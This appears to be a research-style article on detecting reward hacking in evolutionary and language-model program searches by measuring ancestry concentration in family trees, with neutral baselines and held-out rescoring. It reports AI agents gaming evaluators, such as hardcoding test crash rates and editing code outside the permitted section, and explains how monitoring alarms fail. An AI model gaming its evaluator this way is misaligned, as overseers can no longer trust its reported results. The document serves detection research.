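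Suppose a search has four founders, A to D, with four current descendants each. Twelve of the 16 programs contain the same hack:

| Family | Programs with the hack | How the hack entered the family |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | An edit created it |
| B | 3 of 4 | A prompt included a hacked program from A |
| C | 3 of 4 | A crossover took code from A, but the search recorded only the parent in C |
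| D | 2 of 4 | A shared memory entry described the trick used in B |

The parent tree has four equal families, so the effective number of founders is 4. It is still about 3.8 among the hacked programs alone. In the influence graph, every copy of the hack traces back to A, so the hack has one source. If the hack had arisen separately in each family, the parent tree would be the same, but the hack would have four sources.

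Comparing these numbers could help a monitor detect copying. *Migration and horizontal gene transfer divide microbial genomes into multiple niches* makes a similar comparison in bacteria, dividing the diversity of the rest of the genome by the diversity around the transferred gene. A high ratio suggests that the gene spread between families. In the example, dividing 3.8 effective founders by one source gives 3.8, while four separate discoveries of equal size would give about 1.

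An influence graph records which examples were in a language model's prompt, but not whether the model used them. The model might have reinvented the hack in family B without using the example from family A. Researchers could test this by running the recorded prompt many times with and without the example. The EvoTrace records from Pelleriti and colleagues include the prompts and other context this test needs, and their EvoReplay software can rerun a prompt with different context. If the hack appeared in eight of ten runs with the example and one of ten without it, that would be strong evidence of copying.

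How to stop a hack that appears in several families depends on whether it spread by copying or arose separately in each. If it spread by copying, the search must keep hacked programs out of prompts, crossovers and shared memory, as well as barring them from becoming parents. If it arose separately, removing every copy helps only temporarily, because the same language model can find the hack again until someone fixes the evaluator.

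## Open-ended search: many lineages can exploit the same scorer

Unrelated candidates can find the same hack even when nothing keeps their lineages apart. Some searches do keep lineages apart, by rewarding candidates for being different or by making each one compete only with others of its type. These rules can keep the ancestry tree broad whether or not the scores are sound.

### Novelty search

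A score can mislead a search even if the best possible candidate would get the highest score. Suppose a robot has to reach the exit of a maze, and its score is its closeness to the exit. A dead end beside the exit scores better than the first half of the real route, so selection fills the population with robots stuck in the dead end. Researchers call such problems *deceptive*. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains that a search has to pass through low-scoring candidates to solve them.

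Deception leads to premature commitment, not reward hacking, because a robot that reached the exit would outscore the ones in the dead end.

*Novelty search* selects candidates for new behavior and uses the objective only to decide when to stop. It describes each candidate's behavior with a few numbers, such as the robot's final position, and favors candidates whose behavior is far from that of their nearest neighbors. The comparison includes an archive of earlier behaviors, which makes the search less likely to keep returning to the same places. Once several robots have finished in the dead end, finishing there is no longer novel, so selection favors robots that finish elsewhere.

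A flawed reward model can't affect a search that ignores it, but the measure of novelty can also be flawed. For example, if the search compares images pixel by pixel, fresh random static will always count as new.

### A champion in every niche

*MAP-Elites* keeps the score but limits who competes with whom. The designer chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid of cells, or *niches*. For robots scored on speed, the features could be height and weight, and one cell would hold the fastest robot that is both tall and heavy. The search then works as follows:

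1. **Fill.** It generates random candidates, puts each in the cell that matches its features, and keeps the highest scorer in each cell.
2. **Vary.** It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the occupant.
3. **Place.** It measures the copy's score and features. The copy takes the matching cell if that cell is empty or the copy outscores its occupant.

The search repeats the last two steps until its budget runs out. A heavy robot keeps its place no matter how fast the light ones become, so its lineage survives. The archives in OpenEvolve work the same way.

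In preliminary experiments, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns, running each method 20 times. MAP-Elites found better networks than an evolutionary search that selected only on performance, even when they compared only the best network from each run. They suggest that the problem was deceptive and that the other search had no pressure to stay diverse.

Filling many cells doesn't guarantee many founders, because a copy can land in a different cell from its parent and displace the occupant. This is called *goal switching*. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen champions and found that their lineages often passed through many regions of the grid. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) describes a related method in which each cell has its own set of objectives. With five objectives per cell, the ancestors of a final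 solution occupied almost half of the cells on average.

Chance also concentrates ancestry while the grid fills. Suppose ten founders occupy ten cells, and the search fills 990 more with copies of randomly chosen occupants. Families that get an early lead supply more of the later parents. On average, the squared founder shares add up to about 2/11, so the effective number of founders falls from 10 to about 5.5 before any candidate has displaced another.

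Once the grid is full, how well it protects against a takeover by one family depends on where children land and where a hack works. Suppose one of 1,000 cells contains a hack that beats every honest candidate in any cell, and all its descendants inherit it. If each child lands in a random cell, the family will hold 99% of the grid after about 11,500 new candidates. In an ordinary population of 1,000 that picks the better of two random candidates as each parent, the family would need about 12,200 to reach the same share, so the grid gives no protection here. If children always stayed in their parent's cell, the hack would never spread. Real searches fall in between. In Mouret and Clune's experiment, most champions had parents from nearby cells.

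If a hack works in only 50 of the 1,000 cells, its advantage can spread it to at most 5% of the grid. If each cell has a different hack available, every champion can be a hack without any lineage taking over the grid.

### Measuring distance on the tree

Founder shares show how the current candidates divide into families, but not how long ago the families separated. *Phylogenetic diversity* measures capture that separation using the shape of the tree.

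Suppose R has two children, P and Q. P has three children, A, B and C, while Q has one, D. The current candidates are A, B, C and D.

**Mean pairwise distance** is the average number of steps along the tree between two current candidates. A, B and C are two steps from each other, through P. Each is four steps from D, through P, R and Q. The six distances are 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, so the mean is 3.

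**Evolutionary distinctiveness** measures how much of the tree belongs to each candidate alone. It divides the length of each branch by the number of current candidates the branch leads to, then sums the results along the candidate's path to the root. If every branch has length 1, D scores 1 + 1 = 2. A, B and C each score 1 + 1/3 because they share the branch from R to P.

If P and Q are the founders, their shares are 75% and 25%, and the effective number of founders is 1.6. If ten extra generations separate P from R and another ten separate Q from R, the effective number is still 1.6, but D is now 24 steps from each of the others and the mean pairwise distance rises from 3 to 13.

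These measures also differ from ordinary diversity, which usually counts the different behaviors in the population. Five siblings that behave in five different ways have high behavioral diversity, although each is only two steps from the others in the ancestry tree.

### Does a deep tree predict success?

Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, tested whether these measures predict how well a search will do. They used five problems:

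- **Exploration diagnostic.** A candidate is a list of 50 numbers. Its score is the highest number plus the unbroken run of decreasing numbers after it, so 3, 9, 7, 4, 6 would score 9 + 7 + 4 = 20.
- **Count Odds.** A program has to count the odd numbers in a list.
- **Logic-9.** A program earns points for performing nine logical operations, plus one for repeating an input.
- **Sorting networks.** A fixed sequence of comparisons has to sort 30 values.
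- **NK landscapes.** A candidate is a string of 20 bits, and the contribution of each bit to the score depends on three others.

They tested five ways of choosing parents on each problem. The two controls were random choice and a *tournament*, which picks the best of a few random candidates. The other three encourage diversity. *Fitness sharing* lowers the scores of candidates that resemble many others. *Lexicase selection* goes through the test cases in random order and keeps only the best performers on each. *Eco-EA* attaches a limited reward to each subtask, and the reward runs out when too many candidates perform that subtask.

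Phylogenetic and behavioral diversity were not consistently related, and in some conditions one was higher when the other was lower. The family tree therefore contains information that a count of behaviors does not.

On the exploration diagnostic, the methods that maintained more phylogenetic diversity ended with higher scores, leaving aside random selection. But when Hernandez and colleagues compared runs of the same method, most methods showed no significant relationship between diversity and score. With Eco-EA, runs with less phylogenetic diversity tended to score higher, apparently because the population narrowed as it approached a good solution. Lexicase selection showed a positive relationship in the pilot experiment, but not when they repeated it. These results are discouraging for an alarm based on ancestry, because it has to work on individual runs.

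They also used *transfer entropy* to study change over time within each run. It measures how much diversity at an earlier time improves a prediction of the current score, beyond what the score at that earlier time provides. For the three methods that encourage diversity, phylogenetic diversity predicted later scores on the exploration diagnostic substantially better than behavioral diversity did, even tens of thousands of generations ahead. On the other four problems, both kinds of diversity were much less predictive, although phylogenetic diversity predicted better wherever there was a clear difference.

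Hernandez and colleagues describe phylogenetic diversity as a driver of success, but only in the sense that it helps predict success. They argue that past scores would already reflect any outside cause of both diversity and success, but this fails if the cause affects diversity before it affects the score.

The study measured success by the same score that guided selection, so its results are evidence about premature commitment, not reward hacking. If the score were flawed, the same result could even be a bad sign, because a search that explores more widely has more chances to find an exploit.

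The same limit applies to Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020), *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*. They evolved modular robots and found a strong correlation between the diversity of a robot's ancestors and the best performance on a movement task, but the search was also selecting for performance on that task.

Hernandez and colleagues suggested using phylogenetic diversity early in a run to predict which runs will succeed, and report anecdotally that it helped them choose settings. SPLICE later used recorded parents during a run to reserve places, but a hack from another lineage can take a reserved place just as easily.

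### A thousand ways to fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) give a clear example of many different candidates exploiting one scorer. They used MAP-Elites to evolve images for AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each class was a niche, and an image's score in that niche was the network's confidence that the image belonged to the class. At each step, the search altered a randomly chosen image from its archive, and the new image replaced the champion of any class in which it scored higher.

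The researchers had hoped to get recognizable images. Recognizability was therefore the true objective, and the network's confidence was the proxy score.

The search used two ways of representing an image. The *direct* encoding stores the color of every pixel. The *indirect* encoding uses a small network that calculates each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. People choosing images by eye on the website Picbreeder had already used the indirect encoding to evolve recognizable pictures, so the search could in principle have found some too.

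| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved, direct encoding, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| Evolved, indirect encoding, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Real photographs, all | 60.3% |
| Real photographs, classified correctly | 86.7% |
| Real photographs, classified wrongly | 33.7% |

The network was about as confident in the typical indirectly encoded image as in a real photograph it had classified correctly. The researchers judged most of these images unrecognizable without the label, though many contained a feature typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. The direct encoding did much worse overall but still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes.

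The images were also very varied, partly because of how they were scored. The network's confidences add up to 100%, so no image can score above 50% in two classes. An image's descendants can therefore become high-confidence champions in other classes only if they change enough to fool the network in a new way.

Images that look different can still share ancestry. Nguyen and colleagues note that many champions from the same run were related, and that closely related classes often had similar champions. In one run, the champions for three kinds of lizard were nearly identical. They don't report how many founders survived, so these runs don't show that ancestry was broad.

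Their experiments with handwritten digits give firmer evidence. They evolved images for a digit classifier in 50 independent runs with the indirect encoding. Every run produced an image for each of the ten digits, and the classifier gave all 500 images 99.99% confidence. The 50 champions for the digit 1 came from separate runs, so no two share an ancestor and their effective number of founders is 50, the highest possible value. The images still looked nothing like handwritten digits to people. Many of the champions for 1 contained vertical bars, which suggests that the separate runs exploited the same feature of the classifier.

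### Niches also preserve good candidates

The same kind of archive can fill with candidates that people do recognize. Lehman, Risi and Clune, in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, evolved three-dimensional objects, again with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as niches. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's confidences. An object needed about 89% confidence from every angle to score 50% overall, so it was harder to succeed with a trick that worked from only one side.

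Next, 23 people ranked three images by how closely they resembled a class: an object that the classifier had assigned to the class with high confidence, one with moderate confidence, and an object evolved for a different class. Over 20 questions, the object from the other class never came first in the combined rankings. This shows that the scores matched human judgment to some extent, but the test covered only classes where the search had done well. Participants also only had to compare the images with a named class, which is easier than recognizing an object without a label.

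A well-filled grid is also weak evidence of quality. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) evolved sounds in a grid of 10,000 cells and scored them by similarity to a reference sound. It compared a grid based on two hand-picked audio features with grids based on features from a statistical summary of the sounds. It measured diversity as the average distance between the surviving sounds.

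| Grid | Cells filled | Mean score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked features | 89% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Automatic, fixed | 75% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Automatic, redrawn during the run | 44% | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The hand-picked grid was the fullest and had the highest scores, but its sounds were noticeably noisy and much more alike. Candidates can therefore differ on the features that define the niches and still be alike in most other ways. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) argues that this is normal, because the best candidates in different niches tend to share much of their underlying design. That shared design could include a way of exploiting the scorer.

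Redrawing the grid can also change ancestry even when the scorer stays the same. Two champions from separate cells may land in the same one, and the search then drops one of them. A monitor would have to distinguish this effect from a takeover.

### Reading the tree when niches protect families

When niches keep families apart, low ancestry concentration is weak evidence that the scores are sound. The grid could preserve the same families whether every champion earned its score legitimately or each had its own exploit. A monitor would need a neutral baseline from the same grid, with the same rules for placing offspring, and even a match with that baseline wouldn't rule out hacking.

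High concentration can still be informative. If one family suddenly displaces champions in many distant cells, its members probably share something that raises scores almost everywhere. They may share a generally useful improvement, or they may exploit a scoring flaw common to all the niches, such as a missing check on a program's budget. The monitor would have to count these displacements as they happen, because the grid is equally full before and after.

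Checking the champions with a second scorer gives more direct evidence. Nguyen and colleagues showed images evolved against one classifier to another that the search hadn't used:

| Second classifier | Gave the image the same label |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, same design, trained separately | 64% |
| ImageNet, different design | 17–21% |
| Digits, same design, trained separately | 46% |

The classifier with a different design rejected about four-fifths of the labels, so checking the labels against it would have revealed a problem. The classifier with the same design shared many more of the flaws, but the two ImageNet classifiers of the same design both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only about 6% of the images.

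The protection weakens if the search can select on the second scorer too. When Nguyen and colleagues used the average confidence of three classifiers as the score, evolution still produced fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The median confidence was 65.2% after only 4,000 generations.

Retraining the classifier on fooling images had mixed results. For ImageNet, adding a separate class for them cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the new class, so it had partly learned to reject a style. For digits, the researchers repeated the cycle through 15 classifiers, and evolution still fooled the last one with a median confidence of 99.15%.

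## How much a concentrated family tree should change one's mind

Like a medical test, ancestry concentration can give a false positive in a healthy run and a false negative in a hacked one, so how much a positive result should change one's mind depends on how often each error occurs.

### True and false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 runs are hacked and the alarm goes off in 90 of them. If it also goes off in 70% of the 900 honest runs, there are 630 false alarms, and only 90 of the 720 alarms come from hacked runs. If it goes off in 20% of the honest runs, there are 180 false alarms, and a third of all alarms come from hacked runs.

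| Honest runs with an alarm | Chance of a hack before | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 33% | 1.4% |

The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (alarm rate in hacked runs / alarm rate in honest runs)

The ratio in brackets is about 1.3 in the first row and 4.5 in the second. Catching more hacks barely helps when false alarms are common. An alarm that caught every hack but also went off in 70% of honest runs would raise the chance of a hack from 10% to only about 14%.

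The 70% figure may be realistic for a badly chosen alarm. In the population-based training run with 45 image generators, random rankings alone would leave only one founder's descendants about four times in five. In a search like AIDE², which keeps one parent at a time and whose agents hacked less as it went on, the alarm would go off in every run and so provide no information. The assumption that 90% of hacked runs trigger the alarm is also generous, because a hack can spread by copying or arise in several families. If only half triggered it, the chance of a hack in the second row would be 22% after an alarm and 6.5% without one.

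The starting figure of 10% depends on what counts as a hacked run. In Vesper, the check by Ishibashi and colleagues flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs, and 16.6% when its agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. With hundreds of programs per run, almost every such run would contain at least one hack. It is more useful to count a run as hacked only if the family that took over carries a hack, but nobody knows how often that happens. For some systems, 10% may be too low. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an AI critic that looked for common hacks in AlphaEvolve users' evaluators before each experiment, but new hacks still often emerged during the search.

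### No direct test yet

Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no study that measures how well ancestry concentration detects labeled reward hacking, so the alarm rates above are still guesses.

Researchers have tested other detectors directly. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets and compares six language models as hack detectors. On programming problems, *EvilGenie* (2025) compares held-out tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains classifiers on a model's internal activity. Signs of hacking often appeared there earlier than in the final output, but the paper used only one benchmark.

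A similar test of ancestry would need family trees from runs reliably labeled as hacked or honest. *BAITBENCH* (2026) shows one way to get these labels. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and a judge labels a run as hacked if the submitted code contains an exploit or shows a characteristic gap between its proxy score and its performance on held-out data. Researchers could plant similar shortcuts in program-evolution tasks and record each program's parents. With twenty honest runs, they could estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of about ten percentage points, enough to tell a rate of 70% from one of 20%. EvoTrace already includes parents and private test scores, but it has only nine cases of overfitting.

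### Investigating a takeover

A family can take over through chance, a lucky score, a real breakthrough or a hack. These steps help to separate the four:

1. Record every influence on each candidate, including prompt examples and shared memory as well as parents.
2. Simulate the same selection rule with uninformative scores to get the neutral baseline.
3. Compare the family's speed of growth with the baseline, as well as its final size.
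4. Find the ancestor at which the takeover began.
5. Score that ancestor, its parent and the best rivals again, using a held-out or stricter evaluator.
6. Rerun the search several times from just before the takeover.

| Test | Chance | Lucky score | Breakthrough | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth against the baseline | Similar | Often faster | Faster | Faster |
| Same tests, fresh random seeds | No clear lead | Lead shrinks | Lead remains | Lead usually remains |
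| Held-out or stricter evaluator | No clear lead | Lead shrinks | Lead remains | Lead shrinks or reverses |
| Reruns | Winners vary | Winners vary | Similar gains often return | Similar exploits often return |

Vesper's agents could look up attempts from any island, and these attempts did not count as parents. If an idea came from one of them, a rerun without the same database entries might not reproduce it.

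### Building the baseline

Researchers in artificial life already use a control of this kind. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes the *neutral shadow model*, a copy of a simulation with selection turned off. In Ecolab, a simulated ecology, the shadow copy makes the same changes in population size but shuffles which species receive them. Other Ecolab studies had treated a species as established once it passed an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. But the real and shadow results were nearly the same between 10 and 50 individuals, so only a count above 50 was good evidence of adaptation.

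For program search, the simulation can keep the real run's number of births, islands and selection rules, but give each program a score drawn at random from the real scores. If the real search never rescores programs, each simulated program should keep its first score. Simulating a thousand trees takes little compute because it requires no language-model calls. If the search uses niches, the simulation also needs a rule for placing children, which can match how often real children moved between niches.

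Both trees must be built from the same units for the comparison to be valid. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs, Moreno and colleagues found that several effects on tree shape changed direction depending on whether the tree tracked individuals or groups of identical programs. They conclude that researchers still need better ways to normalize measures of tree shape and tell their causes apart.

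Suppose the real tree is more concentrated than 95% of the simulated ones. Chance is then a poor explanation, because it would produce such a tree only 5% of the time. But the false-alarm rate can be much higher than 5%, since real breakthroughs also make a tree more concentrated than chance would. A search that often makes breakthroughs could trigger the warning in 70% of the runs that don't exploit the reward model.

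### Measuring speed

The odds of belonging to a family are its share of the population divided by everyone else's. If a family grows from 10% to 80% of the population, those odds rise from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. If this takes six rounds, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.8 per round, so members leave about 1.8 times as many descendants per round as outsiders. If it takes 60 rounds, the factor per round is only about 1.06, which chance can produce much more easily in a small population.

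Fast growth shows that a family had a large advantage in selection, whatever the reason. The scores of its later members help rule out luck. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), which uses family trees to guide a search for neural network designs, values each family by the average score of a fixed top percentage of its members. Under its assumptions, a growing family can keep a high value only if a lasting share of its new descendants score well. A family whose founder had one lucky score would therefore lose its high value as ordinary descendants accumulated. But a family would keep its high value whether every child inherited a hack or a real improvement.

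### Finding where the takeover began

A researcher can find the start of a takeover by following the leader's lineage forwards and calculating how much of the current population descends from each program. In this invented example, A to D are successive generations, and R is the best program from a rival family.

| Program | Current population descended from it | Proxy score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
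| A | 96% | 61 | 60 |
| B | 94% | 62 | 60 |
| C | 91% | 88 | 43 |
| D | 35% | 89 | 44 |
| R | 3% | 66 | 65 |

The takeover probably began with C. Its proxy score is 26 points above its parent's, and nearly the whole population descends from it. D came too late to explain the takeover, because most of the population doesn't descend from it.

C's held-out score is 17 points below B's, which suggests a hack. Because C and B differ by a single edit, the researcher knows which code to read first. The takeover has also nearly eliminated R's family, which has the best held-out score. The edit in C may not be the whole cause, though, because it could have activated a flaw that was introduced in A and had no effect until then.

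### Lucky scores

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example of scores that fell on retesting. It describes two searches for *intrinsic rewards*, bonuses that encourage a learning agent to explore, here by picking up objects or opening doors in a small simulated world. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates new candidates near earlier high scorers. The other drew the same number of candidates at random.

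Each candidate's score was the average success rate of agents during training, across three random seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then retested the top three candidates from each search with ten new seeds per task.

| Search | Original score | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
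| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell on fresh seeds, as the winner's curse would predict. But the three random-search finalists were also selected for high scores, and their scores rose. Metoyer points out that the winner's curse alone doesn't predict this. The fresh seeds may have been harder or easier than the original ones, and differences between processors added noise. The study tested neither explanation. The three falls also weren't fully independent, because two of those finalists came from the same generation and had shared their original seeds.

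A candidate can still be useful even if its score is inflated. On a task that neither search had used, agents trained with the reward chosen from the CMA-ES search averaged 0.457, while those trained with the reward chosen from random search averaged 0.298.

An advantage gained by luck can also last. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. If several versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score overstates that version's true performance by about 1.0 standard deviation with four versions and 1.8 with 16. When the loop reuses the same test items, a later version may have to beat that inflated score, which Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. Their results are consistent with lock-in, but they didn't isolate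 it as the cause.

In the main study, the final version's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when selection used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Measuring improvement on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. With errors of that size, the 17-point fall from B to C would be hard to dismiss, but a 4-point fall would mean little.

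Scores alone can't always separate luck from a hack. A program's lead will shrink on new tests whether the public tests happened to suit it or it memorized them. When *Harmony Harness* ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on secure coding, it repeatedly found agents that had hardcoded how often different crashes occurred in the search tasks. Someone has to read the code to tell such hardcoding from luck.

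### Rerunning the search

Rerunning the search from just before one lineage took over shows whether the takeover was likely to happen again. Replaying a saved prompt takes less compute and can be done first, but it tests only one edit, not whether that edit's descendants would take over again.

A hack may also fail to reappear in a rerun. If it arises in one rerun in ten, ten independent reruns will all miss it about 35% of the time. Different reruns can also find different hacks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a language-model judge wrongly accepts certain stock answers. It rates each exploit by multiplying how often the model initially produces the answer by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose one exploit makes up 4% of answers and works 20% of the time, while another makes up 0.3% and works 90% of the time. In a batch of 256 answers, the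 first earns about two rewards and the second about 0.7, so the first has an early advantage, but the second could win some runs by chance.

The most informative rerun uses an evaluator with the suspected flaw fixed. If the same kind of program keeps winning with the original evaluator but not with the repaired one, the flaw probably caused the takeover. This rerun also takes the most resources, so it makes sense only after the held-out scores look suspicious.

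### Comparison with direct scoring

Held-out scoring can be used before one lineage takes over. If a held-out check flagged 90% of hacks and 5% of honest programs (again, invented rates), a flag would raise the chance of a hack from the same 10% to 67%, twice the chance after the better ancestry alarm. If the two methods' errors were independent, flags from both would raise it to 90%.

Direct scoring can also take little compute. A search that generates 1,000 programs could score its top five after every hundred, which takes 50 extra evaluations. This could catch a hack that reaches the top before its family has grown, as one did during the long run of Poudel and colleagues' search for memory-saving programs. Checking every program takes more compute. With the stronger model, Vesper used 30% to 33% more tokens per program when a second agent inspected each one.

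Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends validating winners on held-out data after the experiment. It also suggests confirming that code outside the editable section hasn't changed, running each program twice to see if the outputs match, and looking for suspiciously fast evaluations. None of the guide's recommendations uses ancestry, but the check for changes outside the editable section would have caught the hack in Poudel and colleagues' long run.

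Ancestry is more useful when the true objective is expensive to measure, as when it requires human judges or laboratory experiments. If the search records parents, building the tree takes almost no extra work, and a sudden takeover by one lineage can help researchers decide which candidates to measure. After someone confirms a hack, the tree and the record of other influences also show which candidates may have inherited or copied it.

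Held-out scoring can also miss failures, because it reveals only those its tests allow. Metoyer retrained agents with the chosen CMA-ES reward after adding a free action that let them collect the bonus without doing anything useful. Their average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The earlier tests couldn't have shown this weakness, because that action had no effect in them.

### Forcing diversity to silence the alarm

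A designer might respond to the alarm by limiting how large a family can grow. Suppose a population has 20 places and no family may hold more than five. The effective number of founders can't fall below four, so an alarm set at three will never go off. But a family with a hack can still hold five places and the highest score, and the search will still return the hacked program as its answer. The alarm no longer provides any evidence, because it stays silent in both hacked and honest runs.

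The remaining places may not stay free of the hack either, since other families can copy it or find it independently. *Harmony Harness* found repeated hardcoding in runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though that system keeps a varied archive.

A direct reward for diversity creates another score to exploit. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) warns that on hard problems, a language model can earn a reward for varied answers much more easily than one for correct answers. It therefore caps the diversity reward and reduces its weight as training continues. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, describes lost diversity as a significant consequence of reward hacking but uses separate methods for the two problems. Its diversity bonus multiplies the benefit of high-quality images, so the generator can't gain by producing strange, poor ones.

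Keeping a search diverse still has benefits. *VendiEvolve* adds measures of diversity to program evolution, partly because a varied population gives people other candidates to inspect. In the example above, a limit on family size would have kept more of R's family in the population, making recovery easier once someone had fixed the evaluator. A designer who adds such a limit should also include it in the neutral baseline, and base the alarm on how fast a family grows before it reaches the limit.
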